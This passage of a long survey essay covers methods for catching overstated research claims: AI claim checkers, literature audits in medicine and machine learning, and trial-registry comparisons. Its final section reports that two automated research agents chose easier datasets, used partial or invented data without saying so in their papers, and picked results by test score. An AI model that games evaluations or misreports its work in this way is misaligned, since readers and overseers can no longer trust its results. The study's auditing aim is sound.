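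To check the labels, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Their agreement with the models was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The sample is also small. An ordinary correlation of 0.62 from 30 items would have a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.80.

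James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the average of these scores. The best one had an average error of 0.15 on claims it had not seen. That error measures how well the model imitates the other eight, not whether the eight were right.

To show what the score responds to, the researchers took a paper about how a model's numerical representations of sentences move during training, kept its evidence fixed, and reworded one claim. The claim scored 0.1 when it described movement towards the origin as "one of several dynamics". It scored 0.6 with the word "consistent" and a further claim about clarifying poorly represented regions. When it began "We formally prove", it scored 0.85, and the scoring model's explanation was that the evidence contained observations but no proof.

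The score can separate careful wording from bold wording, at least in this one paper, but a reader can't tell from the score alone which condition is missing. James and colleagues count both limited experiments and missing methodological detail as grounds for overstatement, so a claim about all languages and a poorly documented claim about English could both receive 0.6. They recommend reviewing high-scoring papers more closely by hand, and never rejecting a paper based on its score.

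### Looking for limitations that authors left out

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes software that identifies gaps between a paper's claims and its experiments. Five language-model critics read the same paper separately, each looking for one kind of problem: scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility or fairness. The scope critic's instructions, which closely resemble the comparison by hand, are to look for claims of generality that rest on a single domain, claims about scaling that rest on small models, and claims about many languages that rest on tests in English.

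Each concern goes through a short debate. The critic states it and quotes a passage from the paper. A model playing the authors replies, and the critic then revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator rules on whether the concern is valid and can raise up to two narrower concerns.

One debate was about a paper on sound synthesis whose abstract contained the phrase "broad applicability". The scope critic objected that the experiments covered only singing and single instruments playing one note at a time. The model playing the authors replied that broader use was a direction for later work. The critic then narrowed its objection to audio, arguing that the phrase "high-fidelity generation" still went beyond tests on one instrument at a time. The moderator ruled this objection valid and opened a follow-up about the lack of any test with several instruments or notes at once.

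The debates filtered out 13.6% of the critics' concerns. The rest went to a "panel", a single model call with instructions to consider all five viewpoints. The panel often changed a concern's category or severity but rejected only two of 908, so most of the critics' concerns reached the final list.

To score the software, the researchers assembled 1,905 real limitations that authors had left out of 414 papers, 971 from peer reviews and 934 from later papers that criticized the original. Language models extracted these human criticisms and removed any that the authors had acknowledged. Two people who had not worked on the system audited 100 of the limitations, with high agreement on whether each one matched its source and whether the authors had really left it unstated.

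On 100 papers set aside for testing, the software's first ten concerns matched 36.1% of the listed limitations (coverage), and 40.3% of its concerns matched a listed limitation (precision). A single critic that worked through all five categories in turn had 32.6% coverage and 22.5% precision. Another language model judged which concerns matched.

The gain in precision is large, but the gain in coverage is about 20 limitations out of 575, which chance might explain. Precision was 40%, though some of the other 60% of concerns may be valid, because the list is incomplete and any concern that no human had raised counts as a miss. Only 62% of the software's quotations appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78% for the single critic. *Tree-of-Concerns* attributes this to paraphrases that combine several passages. Even if that is right, a reader who can't find the quotation will struggle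 to check the concern.

Scope was the largest category on the list, with 41% of the limitations. A check that uses only the paper can't find every limitation. Without the panel, the software found 45% of the limitations from peer reviews and 32% of those from later papers. Of the limitations that every method missed, 42% required knowledge of later work.

### Running the code behind a claim

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, go one step beyond the paper and run the authors' code where it is public. Their software extracts each claim and gathers evidence from the paper, the literature and the code. It then labels the claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned (the authors might be able to explain the problem) or Unverified. A run counts as evidence only if its dataset *d*, metric *m* and model *θ* match the setting in which the paper reports the result:

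(d, m, θ) of the run = (d, m, θ) of the claim.

Running a paper's code can confirm a claim only under the conditions the paper tested, and a successful demonstration on one dataset doesn't count as confirmation of a result on another. If a paper about "language models" reports English results, a matching run also covers only English. The software therefore checks separately for a mismatch in scope, and a claim that fails this check can't be labeled Supported. By default, the label also requires at least two thirds of the other applicable checks to find enough evidence.

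One paper presented a system that generates three-dimensional city scenes from written instructions, and credited one component with the largest improvement in quality. Yet in the paper's own experiments, removing that component worsened the error score by 4.49, while removing another worsened it by 15.38. A careful reader could have found this mismatch without any software. FactReview then ran the code on the same scene with two instructions, "university campus" and "industrial district". The part of the program that draws the scene received identical descriptions both times. This casts doubt on the claim that text controls the result, which FactReview labelled "Questioned".

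Of the claims that annotators had judged flawed or questionable across 300 papers, FactReview labelled 6.8% as Supported. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, labelled 15.3% as Supported with the same instructions. These reference labels are more reliable than RIGOURATE's because people decided them. But the annotators started from claims that FactReview's extraction step had proposed, which may favour FactReview, although Codex extracted claims about equally well.

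Running code contributed less to these results than reading did. At least one experiment finished for 14 of the 28 papers with code, and eight yielded valid evidence for at least one claim. Without code execution, the rate of false support on those 28 papers rose from 6.5% to 8.0%. When Yue and colleagues instead removed the check on experimental design, which tests whether each conclusion rests on a fair experiment, the rate across all 300 papers rose from 6.8% to 12.7%.

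### Demands for tests that a claim never needed

A critic who has to find gaps will find some, including missing tests that the claim never required. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside machine learning. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models.

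The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, against 92% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI models' correct criticisms were more significant on average than the humans'. Most of the AI models' incorrect criticisms came from three weaknesses: a limited grasp of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, and being so critical that they inflated minor issues. Any of these could lead to an unnecessary demand, such as asking for a test that is already in the supplement. The ratings did not count requests for unnecessary tests separately.

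The last step of the comparison is uncertain. In the same study, two scientists rating the same criticism on a three-level scale agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. Asking several AI models doesn't replace asking a second expert. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Agreement among RIGOURATE's eight models may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among eight people.

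Dividing the work among specialists brings a similar risk. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, 18.5% of the software's concerns were about fairness, compared with 0.9% of the limitations on the reference list. The paper presents this difference as correcting a blind spot among reviewers. But a critic whose only job is to find fairness problems would also be expected to report more of them, and a list built from reviewers' comments can't show which explanation is right.

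The best way to keep requests for more evidence fair is to tie each one to the wording of the claim and ask whether narrower wording would satisfy the critic. Asking Chen and colleagues to measure coding ability is fair while they claim "general capability". If they wrote "mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following" instead, the request would no longer apply, so they can either run a new experiment or edit the claim. If narrower wording would not help, either the request was never relevant to the claim or there is a problem with the tested conditions themselves, such as a missing control. The critic should argue that a missing control is a problem of internal validity.

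### Lost qualifiers

Language models can also distort a claim before they judge it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A typical error was to turn a past-tense finding about the people in a study into a present-tense statement about people in general. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalizations, and most models still overgeneralized when the prompt asked for accuracy. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current models.

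A checking tool will report an overstatement that isn't in the paper if it drops "largely" from a claim, and it will miss a real overstatement if it drops "in English" from the evidence. RIGOURATE reduces this risk by scoring the authors' own sentences, and FactReview stores the source text of each claim and confirms that this text appears in the paper.

Neither safeguard helps when the qualifier is in a different sentence. Chen and colleagues report that the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which they had human ideas. Two sentences later, they write that they do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers who submitted ideas could not revise them. A tool that checks only the first sentence would flag it as overstated. Before accepting that result, a reader should find the sentence in the paper and read the rest of the paragraph.

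## Surveys of whole research literatures

An overly broad title on one paper may be a single author's lapse, but a survey of several hundred papers can show whether such titles are normal in a field. It can also show whether the authors with the most evidence make the widest claims, which no single paper can reveal. If researchers matched their wording to their evidence, they would tend to draw broad conclusions from large, varied samples and narrow ones from small, local samples.

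### Four medical journals

Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, looked for this match in medicine. They reviewed all 533 prospective studies (which enrol people and then record what happens to them) that the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ* published between January 2022 and May 2023. They checked each article for generalisations beyond the national populations studied and for generics, which are statements about a whole group without a number or a word like "some", such as "the drug reduces pain".

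In 52.5% of the articles (about 280), the authors generalised beyond the countries studied. Only 10.2% of those articles (about 29) reported anything that could support doing so, such as similarities between populations. Peters and colleagues found no evidence that articles with broader claims had larger or more nationally diverse samples.

These figures don't measure how many conclusions are false. A drug that lowers blood pressure in Danish patients probably lowers it in Swedish patients too, and the authors may have thought this too obvious to state. The lack of correlation between broad claims and sample size is better evidence that authors generalize out of habit, though leading journals mostly publish large studies, so sample sizes vary less and a correlation would be harder to detect.

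Editors may also strongly influence wording. The share of articles with generics ranged from 12% in *JAMA* to 77% in the *Lancet*, and the two journals' authors seem unlikely to differ that much in how they think about evidence. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* also reports that, in the journal with the highest citation impact, articles with broader conclusions had more citations. Broad wording may have attracted those citations, or broad conclusions may be more common in studies of important questions.

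In *Generalization Bias in Science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue that researchers often overgeneralise without meaning to, because people generalise by default. They cite an experiment about invented animals called lorches. People tended to accept the generic statement "lorches have feature F" even when they knew that only a minority had it. When people heard the statement first, they expected more than 90% of lorches to have the feature. An author can therefore make a generic claim on modest evidence, and readers may take it as nearly universal. The participants were all Western and the animals fictional, so the effect on doctors reading about a trial could be smaller.

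### How far AI evaluations trail the best models

Gringras and Salahshoor surveyed a much larger literature, using software for most of the reading. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts and select the 18,574 papers that evaluated a named model on an applied task. The model also read the full text of 4,766 of those papers.

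To measure how far the tested models were from the best available, they used Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

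A paper's gap is the score of the best model available on the date of the test, minus the score of the best model in the paper. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, or about 1.3 times the difference in score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points per year of publication. It was zero in 17% of the papers, because the authors had tested the best model available.

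The size of the gap depends heavily on the date of the test, and only 18.4% of the full texts gave one. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays:

| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
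| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

In the 746 papers that stated a test date and had a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because 180 days is too short. If most teams ran their tests about a year before publication, the best model at that time was older and weaker, and the gap would be close to the 3.83 in the last row.

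The 746 papers may also be unusual. Authors stated the date in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers, and authors careful enough to give a date may also choose better models. Publication year could matter too, because full texts were more often available for papers from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap was 2.21 points for 2024 papers but 14.01 for papers from 2025 onwards. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would help to separate these explanations. If their gap rose to around ten points, the assumed dates would be the main cause.

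Vague model names add more uncertainty. In 1,897 of the papers, the main model was just "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could check this assumption for 189 papers whose full text named the model, and it made the gap too large in 119 of them and never too small. If every unversioned "ChatGPT" meant the best model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap for the whole collection would be 2.21 points.

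It is therefore safe to say that most of these papers tested models behind the best available, but not that the typical gap was ten points. Testing whether the gap is above zero adds little, because the best available model can hardly score below the one in the paper. The finding that the gap is growing is more reliable, because it held for every assumed delay and on two other capability scales. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who studied 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, measured the age of the models rather than their capability, and found a widening lag.

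### Missing settings and claims about "AI"

Readers often can't tell how authors ran the models either. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode (111 of 524) stated whether it was on. Of those on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them. Authors described their prompting strategy in 71.9% of papers. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied.

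The estimate that 52.5% of abstracts frame their conclusions around "AI" as a class needed a correction, because the software missed some of them. It labelled about 42% of abstracts this way. Compared with labels from the two human coders, it caught about 75% of the class-level abstracts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. A simple correction is

(0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate version. Their estimate was 52.5%, but it would be 50.2% or 58.6% if only one coder's labels were the standard, depending on the coder. The medical audit's figure was also 52.5%, but this is a coincidence, since that audit counted conclusions that crossed national borders.

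Class-level wording isn't always an overstatement, but the count treats an abstract based on a dozen leading models the same as one based on a single cheap model. A stricter measure counts only papers with three failings: their best model was at least 12 points behind; they didn't report whether reasoning or tools were on, or used a basic set-up when a stronger one existed; and they drew a conclusion about AI in general without a human comparison. In four fields where readers would expect a human comparison, 8.9% of papers (790 of 8,921) had all three failings.

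That figure also depends on how the failures are defined. It rises to 36.8% if either a class-level conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough to count as the third failure. If the second failure requires all the set-up faults together, only one paper in 9,434 qualifies.

The audit also departed from its preregistration, a public plan filed before the study. The two human coders needed a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.80 on the papers' main models. They reached 0.68, which should have halted the work until they revised and retested the coding rules. Instead, they switched to always taking the highest-scoring model in the paper, and disclosed that they had not halted.

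Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the test date, tools, prompts, number of runs and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the best models or some other tier, and whether reasoning was turned on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences.

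The test date isn't one of the three, although missing dates caused much of the uncertainty in the audit. The separate specification for the checklist does make a missing date grounds for rejection, and the two versions still conflict. A repeat audit planned for 2028 should show whether the gap has changed, but not whether the checklist was responsible.

### Weak rivals in fluid simulation

A claim that a new method beats the standard ones includes the best standard method. If the authors compared their method only with a slow one, they left the most important condition untested. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines this problem in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow.

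Conventional programs for these equations can trade accuracy for speed, so McGreivy and Hakim's first rule required comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise, a program could appear far faster than another only because it was run at a less accurate setting, even if the two programs were identical. Their second rule required the comparison to use an efficient conventional method.

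They found 82 articles that compared speed, or some proxy for it, with a conventional method. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. Among the 76 favourable comparisons, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. In three articles, the abstract gave the result against a weak conventional method, although the results section or appendix included a comparison with a stronger one, so a reader could have found the problem without knowing anything about fluid simulation.

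The large speedups came from the unfair comparisons. None of the 14 articles with fair comparisons claimed a speedup of more than about five times, while about 20 of the 60 others claimed a hundredfold or more. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger conventional methods. In seven, the conventional method now outperformed machine learning.

The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple geometries, so the seven reversals don't give a rate for the whole field. The judgements came from two specialists in conventional computing, who might be expected to favour it. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They also left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that they describe as orders of magnitude slower than conventional methods for this task. Including it would have made the surveyed literature look worse.

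Apart from speed, McGreivy and Hakim cite serious concerns about how accurate such methods remain with new parameters, how stable they are, and how well they perform on chaotic systems. They argue that authors and journals underreport negative results.

The survey describes work from before 2024, and the methods have since improved. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between methods from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 across 27 disciplines. In the comparisons from 2020–2024 where AI replaced simulation or other scientific computing, it was at least as accurate and no more expensive in 49.5% of cases. However, they accepted each paper's choice of competing method. If weak ones are still common, this share is too high, so the newer survey can't show that the older problem has gone away.

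### Which datasets, which winner

Authors can make a method look better than a strong competitor by choosing datasets that favor it. Roque and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared forecasting methods on a varied set of benchmark datasets, then examined how each method would rank on selected subsets. With just four datasets, about as many as most studies in the field reported, an author could have made any one of 46% of the methods rank first, and any one of 77% rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

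This applies the earlier calculation about dataset choice to real methods and data. It shows how much freedom authors had in choosing datasets, but doesn't measure how many of them used it. The ranking of the methods is now mainly of historical interest because newer forecasting models have appeared.

### A test for missing costs

Manso and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting in the numbers that papers left out. Of their 2,507 comparisons, 86.6% had numerical results for performance, but only 45.3% had them for how much computing the methods required. Authors might omit the computing figures when they make their method look bad.

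For the 1,122 comparisons in which AI replaced an older method, they checked whether numerical costs were more common when AI had performed better. They found no association (χ² = 0.055, p = 0.814). If there were no link, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 81% of the time.

This test sorted the papers by performance, but the suspicion was about unfavourable costs. Other figures in the paper allow a rough check of costs. AI cost no more than the older method in about 86% of comparisons with scientific computing, but in only 17% of those with traditional statistics. Cost ratios were available for 137 of the 297 comparisons in the first group (46%) and 298 of the 825 in the second (36%). They were therefore available more often where AI usually cost no more than the older method, which is what selective reporting would produce. Different reporting habits between fields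 could also produce this pattern, since the share of comparisons with numerical costs ranged from 13% in economics to 52% in the life sciences.

The selection of papers is a bigger problem. Manso and colleagues included a paper only if it gave some indication of cost, in numbers or words, so the sample excludes authors who hid an embarrassing cost by never mentioning it. The 1,122 comparisons also came in groups of about nine per paper, so they contain less independent information than the same number of separate cases would. The result is weak evidence against one kind of selective reporting, and it doesn't test for the most obvious kind, which is leaving the cost out entirely.

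### Too many successes

Another approach is to check whether a literature contains more significant results than expected from the statistical power of its studies. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) proposed such a method in *An Exploratory Test for an Excess of Significant Findings*. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant effect if the effect has some assumed size. Adding up the power of all the studies gives the expected number of significant results.

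If 20 published studies each have a power of 40%, about eight should have significant results. If 16 do, something is wrong, because chance alone would produce 16 or more only about three times in 10,000. If researchers published every significant result and withheld only nonsignificant ones, they would have had to run about 40 studies to get 16 significant results, leaving 20 studies unpublished.

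The calculation needs an estimate of the true effect, which usually comes from the same published studies. If hidden failures have inflated that estimate, the studies will seem more powerful than they were and the test will miss some of the excess.

An excess of successes also doesn't prove that anyone hid a failure. In the fluid survey, 76 of 82 articles claimed success, which would be very unlikely if machine learning won only half of all fair comparisons. But comparisons with weak rival methods could produce that many successes even if every team published all its results. Flexible analysis, in which researchers try several statistical methods and keep the best result, can also raise the count.

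The test can't detect experiments that nobody ran. Suppose all 20 studies tested a drug on adults under 65, eight had significant results, and all 20 were published. Even if every paper claimed that the drug works in "patients", the test would find nothing unusual, because there would be no hidden failures in older people to detect. To find that gap, a reviewer has to list the conditions in each study.

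### From a rate to a single paper

The rate found across a literature is a reasonable starting guess for an unread paper, provided the paper resembles those in the survey. The rate for a narrower group gives a better guess. For generics in a medical article, for example, the journal's own rate is far more informative than an average of four journals whose rates range from 12% to 77%.

The reader should revise the guess after opening the paper. If a fluid-simulation article claims to beat conventional methods and resembles the ones that McGreivy and Hakim surveyed, there is a 79% chance that it used a weak rival for comparison. That chance falls to a little over 50% if the article compared the methods at equal accuracy, because about 34 of the 76 articles did this and just over half of those still used an inefficient rival. A claimed thousandfold speedup should make the reader more suspicious,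 because no fair comparison in the survey came close to that.

Once someone who knows the field has checked that the rival method in a paper is efficient, the 79% rate no longer matters for that paper. Likewise, if the authors name the model and the date, a reader can look up how far the model was behind the best ones and doesn't need a survey's figure. The 79% rate is most useful to people who can't check every paper, such as an editor deciding what to require from authors or a reviewer summarising two hundred abstracts.

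## Comparing the paper with plans, logs and code

A survey can suggest that failures are missing from a literature, but identifying the experiment missing from any one paper requires records from outside that paper. A plan filed in advance shows what the researchers meant to test, a run log shows what they ran, and the code shows how they ran it. If the team in the invented example had trained a Finnish model and left it out of the paper, the log would list the run.

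Medical researchers have long made this kind of comparison. Laws in the United States and elsewhere require researchers, before they start a clinical trial, to register it in a public database and list the outcomes it will measure.

### Registered and published outcomes

To check a trial, a reviewer finds the latest protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began and lists every outcome in it, noting which are primary and when the researchers planned to measure each one. The reviewer then looks for each outcome in the article and its appendices, and notes any outcome in the article that isn't in the plan. A change counts as a fault only if the researchers did not declare it.

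In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked reported outcomes against planned ones for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that tells authors to declare and explain changed outcomes. One researcher coded each trial, a second checked the coding, and a senior academic then reviewed it with the team.

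Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The 87% overstates the problem for the trials' main results, because only 23 of the 756 discrepancies concerned a planned primary outcome. The rest were split almost evenly between missing or misreported secondary outcomes and outcomes that the authors had added. In 13 trials (19%), at least one primary outcome was missing.

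The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters:

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and two also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, in print after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

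Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. Goldacre and colleagues had taken one to seven hours per trial to do this, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* also said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes they printed. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. It can, but the project had accepted every change that the authors declared.

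The trial teams raised a better objection, about how outcomes were counted. In a second *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 of the teams. One team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years without registering those time points, and the project counted 21 undeclared outcomes. That would be most of the 25 it found in the *BMJ*. As with condition coverage, the total depends on how finely the reviewer divides the outcomes. The share of trials with a discrepancy depends less on this, but a trial with one unregistered time point counts the same as one with a missing primary outcome.

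A discrepancy also doesn't prove that anyone measured the missing outcome, since the researchers may have run out of money before the final scans. It doesn't show that the change made the treatment look better, either. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies checked this, and the switches favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials.

### Classifying a missing outcome

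When a result is missing, a reviewer has to judge whether the researchers probably had it. ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials) is a research programme that turned this judgement into a classification. Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome reporting bias in trials*, explain how to use it. The reviewer draws a grid with a row for each trial and a column for each outcome, then gives every empty or incomplete cell a letter. For benefits, the letters are:

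| What the reviewer concludes from the trial report | Class | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed, but the report gives only "not significant" | A | High |
| Analysed, but the report gives only "significant" | B | None |
| Analysed, but the figures are too incomplete to use | C | Low |
| Analysed, with no result given | D | High |
| Measured, and probably analysed and left out as not significant | E | High |
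| Measured, but probably not analysed | F | Low |
| Not mentioned, but probably measured and left out as not significant | G | High |
| Not mentioned, and probably never measured | H | Low |
| Clearly not measured | I | None |

A reviewer can assign classes A to F without outside records, because the trial report shows that the researchers measured the outcome. A machine learning paper that lists a Finnish dataset in its methods but gives no Finnish score in its results would fall into one of these classes. Choosing between G and H is much harder. The reviewer must decide whether the researchers reported selectively or never tested the condition, and without a plan or a log, has only a sense of what such trials usually measure.

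Kirkham and colleagues describe a review of 11 trials of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. All 11 reported how many patients had their seizures reduced by at least half, but only six fully reported how many had stopped having seizures. Both figures come from the same seizure counts, so the other five teams almost certainly had the data. The reviewers had also excluded a twelfth trial because it had "no relevant outcome data". Kirkham and colleagues advise against such exclusions because researchers may have measured an outcome they didn't report.

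A statistical adjustment for the missing results lowered the estimated benefit and raised the estimated harm. Before the adjustment, patients on the drug were 1.5 times as likely to have nausea and vomiting, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 3.15, compatible with no effect. Afterwards the estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.08 to 3.59. The adjusted figure depends on the letters the reviewers assigned, so it can be used to test how fragile the conclusion is, but not to recover the true value.

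ORBIT's researchers examined 283 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, and suspected outcome reporting bias in at least one trial in 96 of them. According to *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, nearly a fifth of the statistically significant results for the reviews' main outcomes would have lost significance after adjustment for this bias.

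Class I carries no risk of bias in this scheme because the trial clearly never measured the outcome, so there was no result to hide. The rating doesn't measure how far the trial's conclusion extends. A trial that never measured a drug's effect on memory provides no evidence that the drug leaves memory intact.

### Registered reports

Reviewers of a registered report judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data, whereas reviewers at an ordinary journal see a study after its results are in. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then have much less reason to drop a disappointing condition, and the reviewers have already read the plan that they will compare with the finished paper.

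*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this difference may come from the choice of hypotheses, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps ones the researchers already doubted.

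Comparing a paper with its registration can't reveal a condition that nobody planned to test. Suppose the invented team registers a plan to train English models of three sizes and reports all three. A reviewer using COMPare's method would find no discrepancies, even if the paper's title covers every language model. But the reviewers of a registered report see the plan before training starts, so they can ask for a Finnish model or a narrower claim.

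### Two systems that write papers

Software can record every machine learning experiment automatically, so a log can be far more detailed than a trial registry. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used logs and code to examine two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to plan a study, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper, with no human help.

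Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. For example, it might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method that learns from examples to predict whether a row is accepted.

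For the first test, the researchers built 20 datasets in order of difficulty. Each step made one thing harder (the rule, the number of different symbols, or the length of the rows) and nothing easier. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the order for every run, and asked the system to choose four. It could see only the names and an invented "best score so far" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

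Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it chose the first four on the list. Random selection would almost never produce this result. When the researchers removed the best scores, Agent Laboratory still chose the first four 80% of the time.

The AI Scientist v2 chose easier datasets when it was shown the scores. It named datasets in 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it was shown no scores. This differs from the cherry-picking that Komiyama and Maehara modelled, because the system chose its datasets before running any experiments. An easy dataset with a high existing score also leaves little room for improvement, so the preference might raise a method's scores without making it look much better than its rivals. The finished paper would show only the four chosen datasets,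 so a reader couldn't tell that 16 others had been available.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the systems cheated with the test data. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. They ran each system 20 times and found no sign that either had trained on test data. But in seven of the 40 runs, the system had used only part of the supplied dataset or made up a new one, and the finished papers often didn't mention this.

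Some of these runs had conspicuous scores, including three from The AI Scientist v2 at 100%. Others could be detected only from the records. One of The AI Scientist v2's altered runs scored 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%, a difference that chance could easily produce. In one Agent Laboratory run, the system invented its own dataset to save time and scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%, so a search for suspiciously good results would have missed it.

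The third test was about which experiments the systems keep. Both systems run several candidate experiments and pick the best using a scoring step that has access to the test results. Researchers normally choose between methods on separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end, because the best of several test scores is partly luck. If five methods each have a true accuracy of 70% and each is scored on its own test of 1,000 items, the best score will average about 71.7%, or about 70.5% with 10,000 items.

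Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other condition, they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidate in both conditions.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, control | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
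|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore select partly by test score, The AI Scientist v2 much more heavily. This selection requires no motive. Agent Laboratory's choice of accuracy measure was just as mechanical. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, all 20 runs reported only that measure, even when the researchers had arranged for the other to look better.

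### Detection with and without the records

Luo and colleagues then tested how much logs and code help an auditor. They assembled 200 research projects for each of four faults: poor choice of datasets, leakage of test data into training, misuse of measures, and selection by test score. Half of the projects in each set had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

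| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged projects that really have the fault, with recall, the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

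F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. With the records, recall was 78% and precision about 72%, for an F1 of 0.75. Tossing a coin for each project would give an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.5, so the papers alone gave the model almost no useful information. Tools that read only the paper will have trouble detecting these faults.

The precision of 72% holds only because half the projects were faulty. If 100 papers in 1,000 had a given fault, an auditor with the same error rates would flag 78 of them and 270 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of the flags would be correct.

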